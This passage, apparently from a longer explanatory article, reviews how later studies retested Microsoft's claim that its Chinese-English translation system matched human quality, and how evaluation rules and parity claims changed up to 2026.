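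Toral and colleagues also reanalysed the ratings from all of Microsoft's campaigns together. Their regression accounted for sentence length, sentence difficulty and rater strictness, and so did not treat repeated ratings of a sentence as unrelated. Reference-HT scored about 5 points higher than Combo-6 on original Chinese (p = 0.06), while Combo-6 was slightly ahead on translationese (p = 0.3). When they ran the regression on the original Chinese alone, the human lead was significant (p < 0.05). By Definition 2, Combo-6 therefore reached parity on original Chinese in the first regression but not in the second, although both used the same ratings for that text.

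Since 2019, WMT has built its news tests from text originally written in the source language. Graham and colleagues credit this change to their analysis.

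## Did the result hold up in later tests?

Two groups of researchers had Microsoft's published translations judged again in 2018, and a third did so in 2019. All three drew on the same translations but used different raters, sentences and questions. On text originally written in Chinese, each group found the human translation, Reference-HT, better than Microsoft's system, Combo-6, although not under every condition they tried.

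### Ranking sentences in article order

Toral and colleagues showed five raters each Chinese sentence with three English versions (Reference-HT, Combo-6 and Google Translate) and asked them to rank the versions, allowing ties. Two raters were professional translators, and the other three were language-technology researchers who were native speakers of Chinese with advanced English. The 503 sentences came from 49 articles and appeared in their original order, with the neighbouring Chinese sentences visible.

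The rankings produced 6,675 comparisons between pairs of translations. Toral and colleagues converted these into scores with TrueSkill, which works much like a chess rating. A translation gains points when it is ranked above another, and gains more if the other has a high score.

| Comparisons | Reference-HT | Combo-6 | Google Translate | Reference-HT against Combo-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All text, all raters | 1.587 | 1.231 | −2.819 | Significantly better |
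| Translated from English, all raters | 0.772 | 1.059 | −1.832 | No significant difference |
| Original Chinese, all raters | 1.939 | 1.199 | −3.144 | Significantly better |
| Original Chinese, professionals | 2.247 | 1.197 | −3.461 | Significantly better |
| Original Chinese, non-professionals | 1.324 | 0.940 | −2.268 | No significant difference |

The split by original language matches the one in Microsoft's own ratings. The split by expertise is less certain. Both groups ranked Reference-HT first, though the non-professionals gave it a smaller lead that was not statistically significant. One group had only two people and the other three, and one of the three finished 18 of the 49 articles. One of the professionals was a native English speaker and none of the researchers was, so some of the apparent effect of expertise could come from better English.

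Nor did the raters agree much with each other. Toral and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.254 among the professionals and 0.130 among the others. If chance alone would produce agreement a third of the time, the professionals agreed on about half of the comparisons and the others on about 42%.

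Toral and colleagues also doubted the quality of Reference-HT. They found "Take a look of the astounding architecture", the misspelling "Los Angles", and a translation that left the loft out of a sentence about a loft conversion. Both professionals ranked Combo-6 above Reference-HT on the loft sentence. Toral and colleagues speculated that the translator was inexperienced or had lightly corrected machine output, although Microsoft had ordered a translation from scratch. But all their examples come from the half of the test set originally written in English, where the translators had to work from faulty Chinese. Even if Reference-HT was a weak benchmark, Combo-6 still fell short of it on text originally written in Chinese.

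### Single sentences and whole articles

Microsoft's raters never saw more than one sentence at a time. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) tested whether this explained the tie. Eight professional translators, hired through the online marketplace ProZ and with nearly 14 years of experience on average, saw Reference-HT and Combo-6 side by side without knowing which was which. They chose the better one or declared a tie.

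Four of the eight translators saw the Chinese text with both translations and judged which one expressed its meaning more adequately. The other four, all native English speakers, saw only the two translations and judged which was better English. Each translator compared translations of 50 whole articles and 104 single sentences, all originally written in Chinese. The team mixed in some translations with shuffled words to catch careless raters, and replaced one translator who performed poorly on them.

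| Question | Unit | Reference-HT better | Combo-6 better | Tie | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Single sentences | 86 | 103 | 19 | .244 |
| Meaning | Whole articles | 104 | 74 | 22 | < .05 |
| Quality of the English | Single sentences | 106 | 66 | 36 | < .01 |
| Quality of the English | Whole articles | 99 | 44 | 57 | < .001 |

The p-values come from a sign test, which ignores ties and calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven.

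When judging the meaning of single sentences, the professionals slightly preferred Combo-6, so replacing crowd workers with professionals was not enough to overturn Microsoft's result. This is hard to reconcile with the ranking by Toral and colleagues, whose two professionals clearly preferred Reference-HT, though they could see the neighbouring Chinese sentences. Each sentence row in the table also rests on only two people's ratings, because Läubli and colleagues discarded those of half their translators, who had seen some of the same sentences in the articles.

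When raters judged whole articles, their preference shifted from the machine translation to the human one, and inconsistent names may be one reason. In a six-sentence article about a new app, Reference-HT always called it "WeChat Move the Car". Combo-6, which translated each sentence separately, called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A bilingual rater could reject "Twitter" in a single sentence, but "WeChat mobile" seems plausible until the name changes in the next sentence. In another article, Combo-6 changed the "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" to the "2016 Python Cultural Festival" one sentence later.

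Context cannot be the whole explanation, because the translators preferred Reference-HT for fluency even when they judged single sentences. Microsoft had not asked its raters about fluency. The result surprised Läubli and colleagues, since fluency was supposed to be the main strength of neural translation. They suggested that Combo-6 translated more literally, and that raters whose first language was Chinese might have been more forgiving of literal translations.

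Läubli told Slator that Microsoft had followed standard practice and that the tie was "not their fault", but he thought the paper's title was "a bit bold". He thought Microsoft should have written instead that bilingual non-professionals gave similar scores to isolated sentences from the human and machine translations.

### A second professional translation

The two groups worked together on the 2020 reassessment. Läubli and colleagues ordered another professional translation of the original Chinese articles from a different vendor, this time with a check by a native English speaker. The check made the text fluent but less accurate. When professional translators compared the two human versions of whole articles, they judged that Reference-HT conveyed the meaning better in 64% of ratings and that the new translation did in 27%. The gap between these two professional translations was wider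 than the gap between Reference-HT and Combo-6, which was 52% to 37%.

Raters preferred the new translation to Combo-6 by 50% to 41% on the meaning of whole articles, but the difference was not significant. By Microsoft's definition, Combo-6 would have reached parity with one professional translation but not another, even with the same kind of text and rater. It would not have reached parity with either on the quality of the English, where raters preferred the new translation by 61% to 18%.

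Läubli and colleagues' published figures for single sentences don't match their text. They treat the new human translation and Combo-6 as tied on meaning, but their figures show 46.6% of 416 ratings favoring the human translation and 34.6% favoring Combo-6. That would be a significant lead for the human translation under the sign test they used elsewhere (p ≈ 0.008). Their figures for whole articles do match the text.

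One of the co-authors, a bilingual speaker of Chinese and English, also marked errors in 150 sentences from each translation without knowing its origin.

| Sentences with | Reference-HT | Second human translation | Combo-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 81 | 103 | 118 |
| An incorrect word | 51 | 52 | 85 |
| A missing word | 37 | 69 | 56 |
| An error in a name | 16 | 19 | 30 |
| Wrong word order | 1 | 4 | 17 |
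| Another error that only context reveals | 6 | 9 | 12 |

Reference-HT had significantly fewer faulty sentences than the second translation or Combo-6, which did not differ significantly from each other. The second translation did worst on omissions. For example, it left out that meetings between Apple and the Chinese retailer Suning were recent. This fits the translators' lower opinion of its accuracy.

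The number of errors found depends heavily on who counts them. Microsoft's team had found incorrect words in 7.64% of Combo-6's sentences, and the co-author found them in 57%. The samples differed, and the co-author read the sentences in context, but a gap this large suggests that the co-author also applied a much stricter standard. The comparison between the three translations is more informative because the same person judged all of them, though a second judge would make it stronger.

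The result also weakens the earlier suspicion that Reference-HT, the human translation Microsoft used for comparison, was unusually easy to beat, at least for text originally written in Chinese. More than half of its sentences contained an error by this strict count, but it was still the more accurate of two professional translations.

### Criticism of the retests, and a larger one

Graham and colleagues agreed that tests should use text originally written in Chinese and show raters the context, but they criticised both 2018 retests for using few raters, who agreed poorly with each other. Both retests also returned to ranking, a method that WMT had abandoned partly because of low agreement between raters. Graham and colleagues added that TrueSkill is designed to rank systems from a limited number of judgments and cannot replace a standard significance test. Neither team had calculated the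 statistical power of its retest. Graham and colleagues reported that Läubli's team used 55 articles. A test of that size would have about an 8% chance of detecting a small difference.

Low power is a good reason to distrust a tie, such as the one on single sentences, but not to dismiss a difference that the raters did find. The result for whole articles is weak for another reason, which is that more than one translator judged each article and the sign test treated their choices as independent. The test gives a p-value of about 0.03 for 104 choices out of 178, so correcting for this could raise it above the usual 0.05 threshold.

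Graham and colleagues then ran their own test, using crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and the same 0–100 scale as Microsoft. The workers scored translations of sentences originally written in Chinese, in the order they appeared in the articles. The 131 workers gave 13,214 ratings, but only half of these came from people who passed the quality checks.

Reference-HT averaged 80.3, significantly higher than Combo-6's 76.5. This 3.8-point lead is close to the 2.8-point lead in Microsoft's ratings of original Chinese. Those ratings covered only 92 sentences, while the new test covered about 900 per translation. Reference-PE, the corrected Google output, scored 76.6 and tied with Combo-6.

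The workers also gave each article a single score. Reference-HT again came first, with 78.9 against 76.0 for Combo-6, but the difference was not significant. Graham and colleagues attributed this to low statistical power, as there were only a little over 100 articles per translation. That is plausible, given that the order was the same. Still, only Läubli's team found a significant difference in ratings of whole articles.

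Of the three retests, this one bears most directly on the parity claim, because it used the same rating scale as Microsoft and also relied on crowd workers. Evidently, raters did not have to be professionals to find the human translations better. But the test changed the source text, the context and the number of sentences at once, so the effect of each is unknown. Graham and colleagues also did not specify whether the workers compared the English with the Chinese or with another English translation, which was the usual method at WMT. They limited their conclusion to Combo-6, not machine translation in general.

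*Assessing Human-Parity in Machine Translation on the Segment Level* (Graham, Federmann and colleagues, 2020) likewise describes the conclusions of human parity as "still overly ambitious at that time". Its co-author Christian Federmann had been on Microsoft's team. Toral and colleagues thank Hany Hassan, the lead author of the parity paper, in their acknowledgements for commenting on their work.

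### New rules at WMT, and new parity claims

In 2019, WMT switched to original source texts and, as the critics had also recommended, began to show raters the sentences of an article in order. An English-to-Czech system that had outscored the human translation in the 2018 contest scored significantly lower than the human one under the new rules. According to Läubli and colleagues, the human lead in standardised scores was 11–22% when raters judged sentences alone, 24% when they judged sentences in context and 39% when they judged whole articles.

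Some systems still reached parity under the stricter rules. In the same contest, a Facebook system tied with the human translation from English to Russian and beat it from English to German. Several systems reached parity from German to English.

Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, pointed out that WMT still relied on crowd workers and machine translation researchers as evaluators. These evaluators saw one sentence at a time and could not look ahead or back. Toral had professional translators and other bilingual speakers compare the best systems' translations with human ones again, this time with access to the whole source article.

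Excluding ties, the translators preferred the human version in 222 of 432 English-to-German choices, so the claim of parity held up but the claim of machine superiority did not. For English to Russian, they preferred the human version in 499 of 905 choices, a significant lead.

The German-to-English test used two human translations, and, as in Chinese to English, the result depended on which one the system was compared with. The translators saw no significant difference between the system and WMT's reference translation, but they clearly preferred the other human translation to the system, in 325 of 544 decided choices. The only rater in this comparison who was not a translator preferred the system to both, but one rater is little evidence about non-translators as a group.

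Even a system that genuinely ties with a human translator overall can fail on individual sentences. For the segment-level study, Graham and colleagues collected at least 15 ratings for each translation of 540 sentences from the same contest. Facebook's system had tied with the human translator from English to Russian, but the researchers found 12 sentences on which the system scored below 50 and the translator above 50, and none on which the reverse was true. In one of the 12, the system had translated "detained" migrant children as "delayed", and its translation scored 2.1, compared with 64.8 for the human one.

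### Machine translation in 2026

By 2026 the strongest systems were general-purpose language models, and ordinary test sentences had become too easy to distinguish between them. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) give an example from that year's WMT contest, a few quoted sentences to be translated into Czech. Raters scored three machine translations and one human translation between 70% and 100%, and most of the errors they marked were matters of taste. Some researchers now claim parity with "layman" translators for widely used languages, a lower standard than the professional one Microsoft set itself.

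In response, Zouhar and colleagues built the Last Translation Benchmark, a collection of 3,456 texts, images, recordings and videos, in 109 languages, that are hard for leading systems to translate. Each example comes with rules that describe the mistakes to look for, and a translation must satisfy every rule to pass. One example is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The men's record makes it clear that the nurses are men. The human translator got this right, but Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a feminine noun for the nurses in Czech.

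Automatic judges may miss an error for the same reason that a translation system makes it, and the rules are meant to overcome this. A model that fails to account for the nurses' sex when translating may well detect the mistake when given a rule to check for it.

However, the benchmark favors human translations over machine translations by design. Contributors could submit an example only if at least eight of ten machine translations failed it and their own translation passed. Zouhar and colleagues caution that the results do not estimate the quality an ordinary user can expect. A system could fail most of these examples and still match a professional on a typical Chinese news article.
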